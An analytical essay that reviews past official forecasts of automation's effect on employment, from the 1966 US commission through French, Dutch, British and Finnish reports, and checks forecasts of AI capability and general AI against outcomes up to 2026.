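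The trend has held up well so far. Doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025 gives eight hours by December 2026, and models now often finish day-long software tasks. But the tests mostly use clearly defined tasks that a computer can mark, and a model that passes them may do worse on a vague assignment of the same length.

The doubling time is also uncertain. METR found faster progress in 2024 and early 2025, with task length doubling about every four months. By December 2030, models would manage tasks that take a person nearly half a working year at the seven-month rate, and 78 working years at the four-month rate. The choice of rate makes much less difference to when models would reach a given task length. They would manage a task of one working month by mid-2029 at the seven-month rate, and by the second half of 2027 at the four-month rate.

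## From what computers can do to what happens to jobs

To get from the length of the tasks an AI model can finish to the number of programmers who will have jobs, a forecaster has to estimate, in order, whether the model is cheaper than people, how many employers will have installed it by the date in question, which parts of the job it will take over, and how much more customers will buy.

Suppose a new program can do 60 per cent of the work of insurance clerks. It pays for itself in half of all offices, and ten years later half of those have installed it, so it does 15 per cent of the work across all offices (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5). If insurers use all the saved time to cut staff, they need 15 per cent fewer clerks to handle the same number of policies. But if they also sell 20 per cent more policies, they need 2 per cent more clerks than before (0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02). A forecaster who considered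 only what the program can do would have expected most of the clerks to lose their jobs.

### The American automation commission

The US Congress created a commission on automation in August 1964, when many people blamed machines for the high unemployment of the previous decade. Its 14 members included trade union leaders and Thomas Watson of IBM but, as The New York Review of Books pointed out, only two economists. According to Conversable Economist (2014), unemployment fell from about 5.0 per cent when the commission was created to 3.8 per cent when it reported in February 1966.

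The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), attributed the earlier unemployment to weak spending. Its argument starts from a simple rule. Unemployment falls only if

*g* > *l* + *p* − *h*

where *g* is the growth rate of output, *l* that of the labour force, *p* that of output per hour, and *h* the rate at which working hours shrink. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by 2.4 per cent a year. The members calculated that another 0.4 points would have kept unemployment from rising, and they saw the fall in unemployment after the 1964 tax cut as confirmation. In their phrase, "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

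They expected no sharp break in technical progress within ten years. One of their studies, of 20 major innovations, found that the time from discovery to commercial product had shrunk from 37 years before 1920 to 14 years after 1945. Because 14 years was still a long time, they concluded that most discoveries that would matter by 1975 were already in commercial development. They were right, since few employers had a microprocessor by 1975, although Intel sold its first in 1971.

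The commission relied on the Bureau of Labor Statistics for its numbers. The bureau projected 88.7 million jobs for 1975, and the actual number was about 86 million. It also projected the mix of occupations well.

| Occupation | Share of jobs, 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Actual, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical | 12.2% | 14.9% | 15.0% |
| Clerical | 15.2% | 16.5% | 17.8% |
| Machine operators and similar | 18.4% | 16.7% | 15.2% |
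| Service workers | 13.2% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Farming | 6.3% | 3.9% | 3.5% |

Clerical work, which computers were already taking over in large companies, grew even faster than projected.

The total was close partly because two errors happened to offset each other. The commission had told the bureau to assume 3 per cent unemployment, because it believed that neither voters nor officials would tolerate slow growth again, but unemployment in 1975 was 8.5 per cent. The labour force was also larger than the projection implied, at about 94 million people instead of 91 million, mostly because so many more women had taken jobs. *An evaluation of BLS' projections of 1980 industry employment* (Tschetter, 1984) found that errors about the labour force and unemployment had offset each other in the same way in the bureau's next three projections.

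The members had written that if unemployment rose again, public policy would be to blame, not technology. The 1973 oil shock was probably more to blame than they allowed for, but they were right about technology. If machines had been replacing workers unusually fast, output per hour should have grown faster than before, but its growth slowed sharply.

Their worst forecast was about race. The members warned that if black and other non-white workers kept the same share of each occupation as in 1964, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate. Even if progress continued at its recent pace, it would be two and a half times the national rate. The actual figure was about 1.6 times. The calculation assumed that each occupation would hire a fixed proportion of non-white workers however many were looking for jobs, but labour markets are more flexible than that.

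### Thirty per cent of French bank staff

In January 1978 two French finance inspectors, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, gave President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing a report on computers that became a bestseller. In the English edition, *The Computerization of Society* (Nora and Minc, 1980), they expected computers linked by telecommunications to raise productivity in services as fast as machinery had raised it in farming and industry, so that services would stop absorbing the people whom other sectors no longer needed. They thought banks could do without up to 30 per cent of their staff over ten years, and insurers about 30 per cent. They also expected "massive" effects on France's 800,000 secretaries but did not try to quantify them.

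Nora and Minc forecast 30 per cent fewer bank staff than banks would have needed at 1978 productivity, and wrote that no bank would have to dismiss anyone. Banks had until recently been adding 5 to 10 per cent to their staff each year. At 5 per cent a year, staff would have grown by 63 per cent in ten years, and taking 30 per cent off that total leaves banks with 14 per cent *more* employees than at the start (1.63 × 0.7 = 1.14). Critics often call the forecast a failure because French banks employed roughly as many people in 1988 as in 1978, but on this reading the banks hired fewer people than it allowed for. It is impossible to say how much of the difference was due to computers, because nobody can observe how many clerks the banks would have hired without them.

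The broader forecast is easier to check, and it was wrong. French services added roughly two million jobs in the 1980s. Nora and Minc were right about what computers could do and what they would cost, and banks did adopt them, but productivity did not jump as expected. Robert Solow, one of the two economists on the American commission, remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Demand also grew. The economist James Bessen has shown that cash machines helped to cut the number of tellers in an average American city branch from about 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, but branches became cheaper to run and banks opened over 40 per cent more of them.

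French unemployment roughly doubled in the decade after the report, which is weak support for its forecast, even though it made the report look prophetic to many readers. Nora and Minc had predicted that a leap in service productivity would cause unemployment, and that leap didn't happen.

The inspectors also saw that small, cheap computers were spreading, but they expected a single large network to matter more. It would work like the electricity grid, and firms would need fewer and fewer computers of their own. Satellites would carry most of its traffic, and IBM would probably control it. The inspectors thought some firms would keep their own computers for the "illusion of independence".

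This forecast looked wrong in 1990. Offices had filled up with personal computers, many of them not connected to a network, and IBM had sold its share in its satellite venture. The forecast looks better in 2026, because companies rent much of their computing from a few giant suppliers and most people who use a leading AI model are using a machine in a distant data centre. The inspectors were still wrong about IBM and about satellites. They expected optical fibre to serve only a few major routes, but it carries nearly all the traffic.

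In France itself, the network forecast was partly self-fulfilling. Cronin (1987), in *Telematics and retribalisation*, calls the report a blueprint for reforming the country's infrastructure. In the 1980s the state telephone service gave away millions of Minitel terminals, which let people look up telephone numbers, book trains and exchange messages ten years before most of them had heard of the Web.

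### The Dutch count the jobs that chips would destroy

The Dutch science minister set up an advisory group on microelectronics in December 1978, chaired by Gerhart Rathenau, a former director of the Philips physics laboratory. (The Rathenau Institute was later named after him.) In an estimate for the group, the government's planning bureau said chips would eliminate about 16,000 jobs a year until 1990.

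Van Miltenburg's *Werkgelegenheidseffecten micro-elektronica* ("Employment effects of microelectronics", 1982) sets out the bureau's assumptions that each new generation of equipment would need 1 per cent fewer workers for the same capacity, and that adding chips to old equipment would save another 0.2 per cent a year. The answer depended heavily on these two numbers, and nobody had measured either.

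The group wrote that it could indicate the direction of the technology to some extent, that the economic effects were much harder to estimate, and that anything about culture was speculation. *Autonome technische ontwikkeling* (1980), published in the Dutch economics weekly ESB, described the report as clear about technology, vague about the economy and almost empty on social consequences. It called the job figures so uncertain that they were hardly worth mentioning.

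A labour market council then ran a Delphi survey, asking about a hundred experts for the probability that employment in each sector would change by 10 per cent. A 70 per cent chance of a 10 per cent fall counted as a fall of 7 per cent. The council estimated that some 95,000 jobs would be lost by 1990, including 9,000 in banking and insurance (5.2 per cent of jobs in that sector). The total loss was equivalent to about 12,000 jobs a year. Van Miltenburg, the council's secretary, noted that this was of the same order as the planning bureau's figure, although the methods were quite different.

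Brussaard, one of the hundred experts, objected in *Werkgelegenheidseffecten micro-elektronica (II)* (1982) that the council had collected opinions and was presenting them as facts. He also thought the economists' calculations were circular. They assumed that chips would raise productivity in a sector by some percentage, held output constant (in the insurance example, no growth in policies), and concluded that employment would fall by the same percentage. He added that nobody could yet measure the effect of a single technology on jobs, even afterwards.

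Van Miltenburg called this a caricature of the planning bureau's model, which compared several technological scenarios, but he conceded that far more of the experts had answered the question about lost jobs than the one about new jobs. He explained that people know which tasks a machine could take over in their own industry, while new jobs tend to appear later and in other firms. This bias probably affects every expert poll about automation, and a second round of questions can't remove it because all the respondents share it.

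By 1990 the Netherlands had several hundred thousand more jobs than in 1982. This doesn't strictly refute either estimate, because van Miltenburg had described the figures as partial and warned that total employment might move in the opposite direction. A forecast with that qualification is nearly impossible to grade and of little use to a minister.

Other causes of job loss were larger. Van Est and Kool (2015), in *Working on the robot society*, report that bankruptcies alone eliminated 150,000 Dutch jobs between 1980 and 1984, or 30,000 a year, almost twice the planning bureau's estimate for chips. They find that steam, electricity and computers never caused a structural crisis in the Dutch labour market over two centuries. But they also find that since the 1980s computers have reduced the demand for people with medium skills, such as bookkeepers, while jobs at the top and bottom of the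 skill range have grown in number.

### American factories and offices in the 1980s

GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the same question in *Advances In Automation Prompt Concern Over Increased U.S. Unemployment* (1982). It described the probability of higher long-run unemployment as "unknown", with forecasters on both sides. Four more detailed studies followed.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984) grew out of a workshop on robots three years earlier. The office did not expect automation to raise national unemployment much in the 1980s, though it worried about semi-skilled workers and the industrial Midwest. It disagreed with enthusiasts who thought better robots would quickly lead to fewer workers, because it found that manufacturers had only begun to use tools that were already good enough for most near-term uses.

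The Office of Technology Assessment also printed a forecast by industry analysts that sales of factory automation would grow from under $5 billion to between $20 billion and $30 billion by 1990. In a footnote, the office added that the consultancy Arthur D. Little put the 1982 market at over $24 billion because it counted more kinds of equipment. The forecast could therefore be judged as met eight years early or as missed, depending on which equipment is counted.

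The caution about adoption was sensible. General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars modernising its plants in the 1980s, and some of the most automated were less productive than the California factory it ran with Toyota, where the machinery was fairly ordinary.

In 1985, when about 45 million Americans worked in offices, the Office of Technology Assessment expected computers to slow the growth of office jobs, especially clerical ones. *Computer Chips and Paper Clips*, a 1986 report by a National Research Council panel on women's office work, reached a similar conclusion and did not predict mass job losses. *Technology and Employment*, a 1987 report by another academies panel, concluded that new technology was unlikely to raise total unemployment significantly, although displaced workers would need more help.

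| Subject and year | Expectation | What happened | Deciding link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories, 1984 | Little effect on national unemployment in the 1980s | Unemployment fell from 7.5% in 1984 to 5.6% in 1990; factory jobs hardly changed | Adoption was slow |
| Offices, 1985 | Slower growth, above all in clerical work | Clerical jobs rose from 16.4 million in 1983 to 18.6 million in 1990, then stayed level until 2000 | Tasks changed, as expected, but gradually |
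| Women's office work, 1986 | Slower growth without mass job losses | The same | The same |
| Whole economy, 1987 | No significant rise in total unemployment | Unemployment fell from 6.2% in 1987 to 4.0% in 2000 | Demand kept up with productivity |

All four forecasts were about right, but fairly safe. Someone who knew only that earlier fears about automation had not come true could have made the last one. The 1987 panel also expected the skills needed for entry-level jobs to change only gradually. That understated the trouble ahead for people without degrees, whose pay fell further behind that of graduates in the 1980s and 1990s.

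The Office of Technology Assessment had a better insight in another congressional study of the mid-1980s, on displaced workers. It identified the people affected by trade and technology as those with routine tasks, "manual and mental". Economists reached much the same conclusion from detailed data nearly twenty years later, and it explains why bookkeepers lost ground while cleaners and managers didn't. The office was also wise to include trade. American manufacturing lost about a third of its jobs between 2000 and 2010, and economists attribute much of the loss to imports from China, though they disagree on the share.

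The more pessimistic forecasters of the early 1980s expected technology to create mostly low-skilled jobs. Bishop and Carter, in *How accurate are recent BLS occupational projections?*, note that some of them based this forecast on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections. But managerial and professional jobs grew quickly.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' own record suggests how much accuracy is possible. The bureau's *BLS total employment projections usually close* reports that it projected 19 per cent more jobs for 1980–90, and the increase was 20 per cent. For 1984–95 it projected 15 per cent and the increase was 22 per cent, an error of about seven million jobs. *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* (Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri, 1997), written by bureau employees, still called the projections for 1995 "relatively accurate". *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999) found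 that the bureau had predicted broad occupational trends fairly well but had not improved over the decades.

Larry Ruff argued in 1970 that nobody can work out the social effects of a technology. Official forecasts of total employment have been better than he would have expected, and often better than forecasts of what computers could do. But they were good because the number of jobs mostly follows the number of people who want to work, which changes slowly. The record of forecasting how technology affects jobs supports his argument much more strongly.

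### Language models and the youngest workers

The National Academies returned to the subject in 2017 with *Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce*, and again in 2024 with *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist now at Stanford, and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, chaired both committees. By 2017 other researchers had published well-known estimates, including one that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. That estimate was about what computers could do, and the 2017 committee did not turn it into a forecast of unemployment. The committee expected large advances in AI that would automate some jobs, change others and create new ones, and it mainly asked for better data.

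The 2024 committee was able to study language models, and thought they could raise productivity substantially. It was uncertain how quickly this would happen, and again did not estimate how many jobs would be lost. It paid most attention to whose expertise AI would make more valuable and whose it would make less valuable. In an early study of about 5,000 customer service agents, co-written by Brynjolfsson, an AI assistant raised productivity by 14 per cent on average and by about a third for novices.

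In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a study of the payroll records of millions of American workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Older people in the same occupations had kept their jobs. This is compatible with the finding that AI helps novices do more, because a tool that makes each beginner more productive can also let a firm manage with fewer of them.

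Other economists doubt that AI is the cause. Job advertisements for programmers began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, as interest rates rose and technology companies ended their pandemic hiring spree. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had been changing only slightly faster than when personal computers and the internet arrived, and that the shift had begun before ChatGPT. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. The workers saved about 3 per cent of their time, and their pay and hours had not measurably changed.

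The Stanford group partly answered this by comparing workers of different ages and occupations within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hit a whole firm at once. Its result also held when it left out technology firms. The other studies do not directly contradict it, because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, and a 13 per cent fall in their employment hardly shows in national totals. Economists at Anthropic, which sells AI models and so has an interest in the answer, reported in March 2026 that they had found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but some signs that firms were hiring fewer young ones.

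AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in a few occupations but has not yet had a visible effect on total employment. This fits the academies' caution in 2024, although their committee could hardly have been wrong, because it gave no number. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising unusually fast, but Furman found only weak signs of that so far.

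Most of these studies use data from before models could finish a day's programming on their own, so they may be of little use for predicting the next few years. The 1966 commission estimated that a major technology needed perhaps five years after its first commercial use to have a large effect on the economy. Counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that period ends in November 2027.

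## Parliamentary offices in Europe

The French and Dutch reports on jobs each answered one question from a government. The technology offices of European parliaments have to cover whatever members may soon debate. They mostly do this by writing short briefings that summarise what researchers know now and, in a few offices, by also running structured scans that compare many future technologies and sometimes rank them.

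### Why a good briefing is hard to grade

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which dates from 1989, specialises in four-page briefings called POSTnotes. An adviser interviews researchers, companies and officials, writes a summary and sends it to outside reviewers. The notes mostly describe the present rather than forecast the future. The October 2020 note on machine learning, for example, explains why people often can't tell how a neural network reached a decision, and that explanation is still accurate.

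When a briefing looks ahead, it usually reports other people's forecasts. In August 2016 POST cited estimates that between about a tenth and about a third of British jobs were at risk from automation by the 2030s. It didn't choose between them, so it will deserve little credit or blame for the outcome. Most other forward-looking sentences in such briefings say "could" or "may", so Mullins's rules would exclude them.

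The subjects an office chose are more revealing, since they show what it thought members would soon need to understand. POST published its long introduction to AI in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. A member who relied on POST's notes would probably have learned about language models no earlier than anyone else.

### How Finland ranked a hundred technologies

The Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future has assessed new technologies since the 1990s. In 2013 it published a ranking of 100 of them, with the scores, which makes it much easier to check than the other offices. Linturi, Kuusi and Ahlqvist (2015), in *100 opportunities for Finland and the world*, give an updated English version. Ville Vähämäki, the member of parliament behind the project, had asked for a tool that could sort technologies automatically. The procedure they came up with relied heavily on human judgement:

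1. **Collecting.** About 600 people joined a Facebook group, and about 100 of them suggested articles on possible breakthroughs.
2. **Choosing.** The three authors picked 100 technologies. Each had to rest on published science, be available to users somewhere by 2020 and have a good chance of vast worldwide use by 2030.
3. **Judging impact.** Four people met and rated every technology's potential in 20 areas of life, such as passenger transport, health care and learning. They could give 0, 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 points, and made 2,000 of these judgements.
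4. **Judging readiness.** Two of the authors rated how mature each technology was and how well placed Finland was to profit from it.
5. **Multiplying.** They multiplied total impact by readiness and gave four stars to the top 25 technologies, three to the next 25, and so on.

The formula was

*score* = (*I*₁ + *I*₂ + … + *I*₂₀) × (2*M* + *S* + *R* + *K* + *A*)

where each *I* is the impact in one area, *M* is maturity (from 1 for a published principle to 4 for a product in a growing market), *S* is scientific interest (0 to 2), and *R* is 1 if many independent groups are developing the technology. *K* and *A* measure Finnish know-how (0 or 1) and Finnish companies' access to customers (0 to 3). A separate global list sets both of these to zero.

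Such a score isn't a probability, so it can't be used to calculate a Brier score. A grader can still check the forecasts in the descriptions and whether the highly ranked technologies turned out to matter most.

### What the first edition expected of AI

Neural networks appeared only in entries on other topics. A two-star entry on predictive analytics listed them as one of several statistical methods, and an entry on simulating the brain mentioned them under the name "deep learning".

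| Entry | Stars | Expectation | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 4 | Consumers can buy them in 2018–2020, as carmakers promise; robot taxis are probable by 2030 | Wrong on sales; taxis already run in several cities |
| Glasses that add information to what the wearer sees | 4 | Google Glass will probably be common in 2030 | Google gave up on it; rivals sell similar glasses, but few people wear them |
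| Speech recognition and translation | 3 | By 2030 people may be able to chat online in their own languages, at least the main ones | Right, and several years early |
| Recognising emotions | 3 | By 2030 a digital assistant can probably have its owner's face and voice | Right, and early |
| Simulating the brain | 3 | By 2030 AI may matter more than the brain-mapping projects | Right |
| Predictive analytics | 2 | Neural networks may find early signs of change in large amounts of data | Right, but a small part of what they do |

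The sentence on the brain was the most perceptive. The European Union had just committed about a billion euros to a ten-year attempt to simulate the human brain. After describing the project, Linturi and colleagues suggested that applications of AI might be more important by 2030, mentioning Google's work and Geoffrey Hinton's software. The project ended in 2023 without a working simulation of a whole brain. Readers could easily have missed this suggestion, though, because its entry came 46th in the global list.

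Whether the forecast for self-driving cars was right depends on which sentence is used to judge it. In 2020, nobody could buy a car that drove itself everywhere without supervision. But the list only required that some version of a technology be available to users by 2020, and Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, that October. Trains in vacuum tubes were listed under the same rule, and they still don't carry passengers.

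Denser computer chips ranked first in the global list. The forecast was that Moore's law would continue for at least a decade, increasing density about a hundredfold. Doubling every two years gives only a 32-fold increase in ten years, and the industry fell well short of that. Apple's phone processors had about 22 million transistors per square millimetre in 2014 and about 180 million in 2023, an eightfold increase.

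Vähämäki wrote in the preface that the ranking was "absolutely right at this point in time" but would certainly be wrong within a year, so the committee should keep updating it. The committee has done so, with a follow-up in 2016 and a second full edition in 2018, according to *Radical Technology Inquirer*, a page by EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology offices.

### Neural networks move to first place

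The second edition appeared in English as *Societal transformation 2018–2037* (Linturi and Kuusi, 2019). It looks about 20 years ahead and lists 100 aims for legislation and 200 new professions. The preface calls it "perhaps the most important book ever written about radical technologies".

Its method was more careful than the first edition's. Linturi, Höyssä and colleagues (2022), in *Radical Technology Inquirer*, report that the online group had grown to as many as 2,600 people, and that the authors chose 1,600 articles from its suggestions. Two authors again made 2,000 judgements of impact, but 88 experts then reviewed the work in 12 workshops. The points also had clearer meanings:

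| Points | Potential effect in a developed country |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some concrete benefit |
| 3 | €2–20 per person a year, or 1–10 hours of a person's time |
| 5 | €20–200 per person a year, or 10–100 hours |
| 10 | Over €200 per person a year, or a weekly effect on at least one person in ten; makes a new way of organising the area possible |
| 20 | The same size of effect, and the new way can't work without it |

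The score became simply total impact times maturity, with maturity now rated from 1 (a credible theoretical model) to 7 (competing products with rising demand). Linturi (2018) presented the top 25 at the launch that April.

| Rank | Technology | Impact | Maturity | Score | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neural networks and deep learning | 191 | 5 | 955 | Right |
| 2 | Self-driving cars and trucks | 134 | 5 | 670 | In service, but people still drive almost all vehicles |
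| 4 | AI that does local work from anywhere | 159 | 4 | 636 | Well under way in programming and translation |
| 8 | Speech recognition and interpreting | 93 | 6 | 558 | Right; phones interpret conversations |
| 10 | Scanners that identify materials | 103 | 5 | 515 | Still mainly for specialists |
| 17 | Chatbots | 83 | 5 | 415 | Much too low |

Ranking neural networks first in 2018 was impressive, though less surprising than it would have been five years earlier. By then, programs using them had won at Go, and Google had used them in its translation service for more than a year. The maturity rating of 5, for competing production prototypes, was arguably too low given how widely they were already used. A rating of 7 would have raised the score to 1,337.

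Speech and translation rose in the global list from 29th in the first edition to 8th in the later one, although the formulas differ, so a difference of a few places means little. "Open data and big data", which had come first in the Finnish list, was no longer a single entry. The later edition split it up on the grounds that the greatest unrealised potential had moved from collecting data to processing it. This describes the years between the editions well, and the years since even better. The later edition also concludes that a small group has too narrow a view to find unexpected breakthroughs, which probably helps explain why neural networks were so hard to find in the first edition.

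### Why chatbots came seventeenth

The detailed scores show where the 2018 edition went wrong. Chatbots got 10 points each for remote communication, automating work and entertainment, but only 5 each for acquiring information and for learning, two of the things people now use them for most. They got no points for helping people with disabilities, although a blind person can now ask a chatbot what is in front of the camera.

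By the edition's own definitions, its score of 5 points for information was too low within eight years. A score of 10 required a weekly effect on one person in ten. In 2025 the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford found that 24 per cent of people in six countries used generative AI every week to look for information.

The ranking also treated neural networks, chatbots, speech recognition and AI workers as separate technologies, each with its own obstacles. One language model now does the work of all four. An analyst who rates technologies one at a time can see that each is promising but miss what happens when they merge. Linturi and colleagues acknowledge that their scores leave out a technology's indirect effects on other areas of life, but missing the merger seems a more serious problem for AI.

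Another difficulty is that multiplying by maturity favours technologies already on the market. Under the 2013 formula, a technology with strong scientific interest and many developers scored 2.2 times as much in the global list when it was on the market as when it was only a published principle (11 divided by 5). In 2018 a technology at the highest maturity level scored seven times as much as one with the same impact total at the lowest. The 25th technology scored 360, so a technology at level 1 would have needed an average of 18 points out of 20 across all areas of life to enter the top 25. Even neural networks, which had the highest impact total in the top 25, would have missed the list at level 1.

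The method is supposed to find early signs of change. Its designers had in mind the internet of 1993, which was immature but had some promise almost everywhere, and they thought it would have received between 1 and 5 points in most areas. With 5 points in all 20 areas and a maturity level of 3, it would have scored 300, too low for the top 25 of 2018. Other technologies in 1993 might have scored lower than those of 2018, but the example doesn't support the formula as well as its designers suggest.

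They instead defend the total by arguing that a technology that helps a little in many areas attracts money from many industries, which speeds up its development. Cloud computing scored 399 with no rating above 10, while a cure for dementia scored 132 despite getting 20 points for health. The total is a reasonable way to predict where companies will invest, but it is less useful for deciding which breakthrough would change people's lives most.

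One forecast in the 2018 edition is still open. According to the Parliament of Finland's summary, several of the technologies would each have more effect by 2037 than the internet and smartphones. AI has a good chance of meeting that standard, but it is hard to name another technology on the list that is close.

The committee's third full edition, *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026), relies on AI, the technology that the second edition ranked first. Generative AI helped to carry out the whole procedure. The appendices run to more than 2,000 pages and are designed mainly for AI systems to read.

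### Language models before ChatGPT

Elsewhere in Europe, parliamentary bodies published few forecasts about AI before 2019, and those that did seldom considered programs that write. France's parliamentary technology office, OPECST, published a report on AI in March 2017. The report discussed deep learning at length and aimed to "demystify" AI. It could hardly have named the transformer, the method behind ChatGPT, which Google's researchers introduced three months later. But it also gave readers little reason to expect one program that could handle almost any written request.

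A special House of Lords committee on AI reported in April 2018, the same month as Linturi's launch. Its members complained that popular culture made people picture AI as a humanoid robot or as a highly intelligent voice that could help with all sorts of tasks. They were right that neither existed at the time, but the voice did within about six years, so the passage would have badly misled anyone who read it as a forecast. The committee also called forecasts of AI's effect on jobs "inevitably speculative", which was easier to defend.

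The Rathenau Institute, which advises the Dutch parliament, came closest. In 2020 it studied which new technologies might spread disinformation over the next few years, and its list included programs that write text, as well as cloned voices, faked video and chatbots. The institute also led a 2021 study of faked video for the European Parliament's technology panel, STOA, and that study discussed machine-written text too. Germany's Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (TAB) had raised related worries in short papers on automated social media accounts in 2017 and faked video in 2019.

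These offices were right that convincing fakes would become cheap and common. They deserve only partial credit for anticipating language models, because OpenAI had already shown in February 2019 what GPT-2 could write, and the offices saw such programs mainly as tools for deception. The Dutch report, for example, prepared readers for fake news articles but not for schoolchildren using language models to do their homework.

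In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, Steffen Albrecht of TAB published a study of it at the request of the Bundestag's research committee. He explained that the program produced fluent text that could be false, and he saw promising uses in schools, public administration and making information accessible to people with disabilities. Those uses have all developed since, but many people were already trying them when the study appeared. He sensibly treated most of the longer-term effects as open questions, so the study contains few forecasts to assess.

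The Rathenau Institute followed with a study of generative AI in December 2023. The institute warned that the technology worsened existing risks of digitalisation and doubted that current policies were sufficient. Later events have supported the warning, though it is mainly a judgement about policy.

### What they wrote about general AI

| Body and year | Position on general AI |
|---|---|
| OPECST, 2017 | No scientific reason to expect it in the short or medium term |
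| House of Lords committee, 2018 | Concentrated on narrow systems that do specific tasks |
| STOA, 2018 | Published essays that disagreed |
| STOA, 2020 | Impossible with current technology |
| POST, 2024 | Described it as theoretical |
| OPECST, 2024 | Doubted that larger language models alone would lead to it |

STOA's 2020 introduction to AI, by Philip Boucher, is the clearest example of a confident forecast that was wrong. He defined general AI as algorithms that show intelligence "in a wide range of contexts and problem spaces", and wrote that it was "not possible with current technology" and would need a paradigm shift. He mentioned advanced evolutionary methods, quantum computing and copying the brain as approaches. STOA published the report in June, within weeks of OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training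 for each task.

Today's leading models meet Boucher's definition, and they were developed from the technology of 2020 without any of his three approaches. They are still neural networks, mostly transformers, so training them to reason through long problems does not seem to be a paradigm shift, though his defenders could argue that it was. He would have a stronger case under a stricter definition that required human ability at everything, because the models make mistakes with images.

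STOA had handled the question better two years earlier, when it asked four experts whether people should fear AI and printed their separate answers. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, argued that runaway growth in machine intelligence was a myth, partly because different abilities needed different designs and each improvement needed long testing. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thought the risk from machines more intelligent than people was real enough to prepare for. One design now handles language, mathematics and programming, which counts against Bentley's point about designs. His point about testing has held up better, since companies use enormous amounts of computation to train and check their models. STOA made no forecast itself, but it showed readers that informed people disagreed, which the 2020 introduction did not.

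OPECST's position in November 2024 is harder to judge. In its report on ChatGPT and its successors, the office predicted that models would handle images and sound as well as text, and would act more independently as "agents". Both forecasts were right, although companies were already selling early versions. Its doubts about language models look too strong in one respect, since the models have improved much more than many sceptics expected. But the statement about size alone may still be correct, because the models of 2026 aren't just larger than those of 2022. They also learn by practising on problems and use other software.

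The boldest forecast came from another House of Lords committee, which reported on language models in February 2024. The committee thought it "almost certain" that AI would not threaten human existence within three years, and "highly likely" that it would not within ten. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, these phrases mean at least 95 per cent and 80 to 90 per cent respectively. The committee also considered an AI catastrophe with thousands of British deaths unlikely within three years, but didn't rule it out. Neither an existential threat nor such a catastrophe has occurred, and the three years end in February 2027. Most experts would have agreed about such a short period, so being right will be weak evidence of the committee's skill. The ten-year forecast is more informative because it allows a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being wrong.

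## Official reports on AI from 2016 to 2026

In 2024, the House of Lords committee gave rough probabilities with its forecasts, which official bodies rarely do for AI. In the past ten years, some bodies have reported a consensus of experts, and others have described several possible futures without saying which is most likely. A few now test the newest AI models repeatedly and publish the results.

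### From "2030 to centuries" to "at least decades"

In May 2016 the White House formed a subcommittee on AI with members from 20 federal departments and agencies. Over the next few months the White House science office held five public workshops and collected 161 written submissions. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates research across the federal government, published the resulting report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that October. The council defined general AI as a system at least as capable as a person across "the full range of cognitive tasks". It wrote that private-sector experts agreed general AI was at least decades away, and that its own technology committee shared this view.

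The experts agreed much less than this suggests. The council's position is firmer in the main text than in the footnotes, and firmest in the covering letter, which the president's science adviser and chief technology officer signed.

| Where in the document | When general AI might arrive |
|---|---|
| Footnote to the consensus | Experts' dates range from 2030 to centuries from now |
| Chapter on research | Half of the researchers in one survey gave at least a 50% chance by 2040 |
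| Main text | Not for at least decades |
| Covering letter | "Very unlikely" in the next 20 years |

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford had run the survey in 2012 and 2013. Their median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance by 2022 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040. By 2036, when the letter's 20 years end, a straight line between those points gives about 41 per cent, which few people would call "very unlikely".

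The council had some reason to discount the survey. Fewer than a third of the people Müller and Bostrom invited had answered, and some respondents came from conferences on general AI, whose participants probably expected it sooner than most. The council also pointed to a long history of excessive optimism. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the best chess player within ten years, but this took forty years.

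But its other evidence gave as much reason to doubt late dates as early ones. It cited the Tauri Group's finding that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip. It also noted that the pace of recent progress had surprised experts. In the ImageNet contest, the best program's error rate had fallen from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015. The council then relied on the same community of experts for a forecast at least 20 years ahead.

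The council's advice did not depend much on the date. It thought that worries about superintelligent machines should have "little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not they were justified. It also recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, called this result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

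Hibbard (2016) was more critical of the report in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*. The council had written that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. Hibbard thought a better comparison was the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew they were understating AI's impact and did so to avoid alarming the public.

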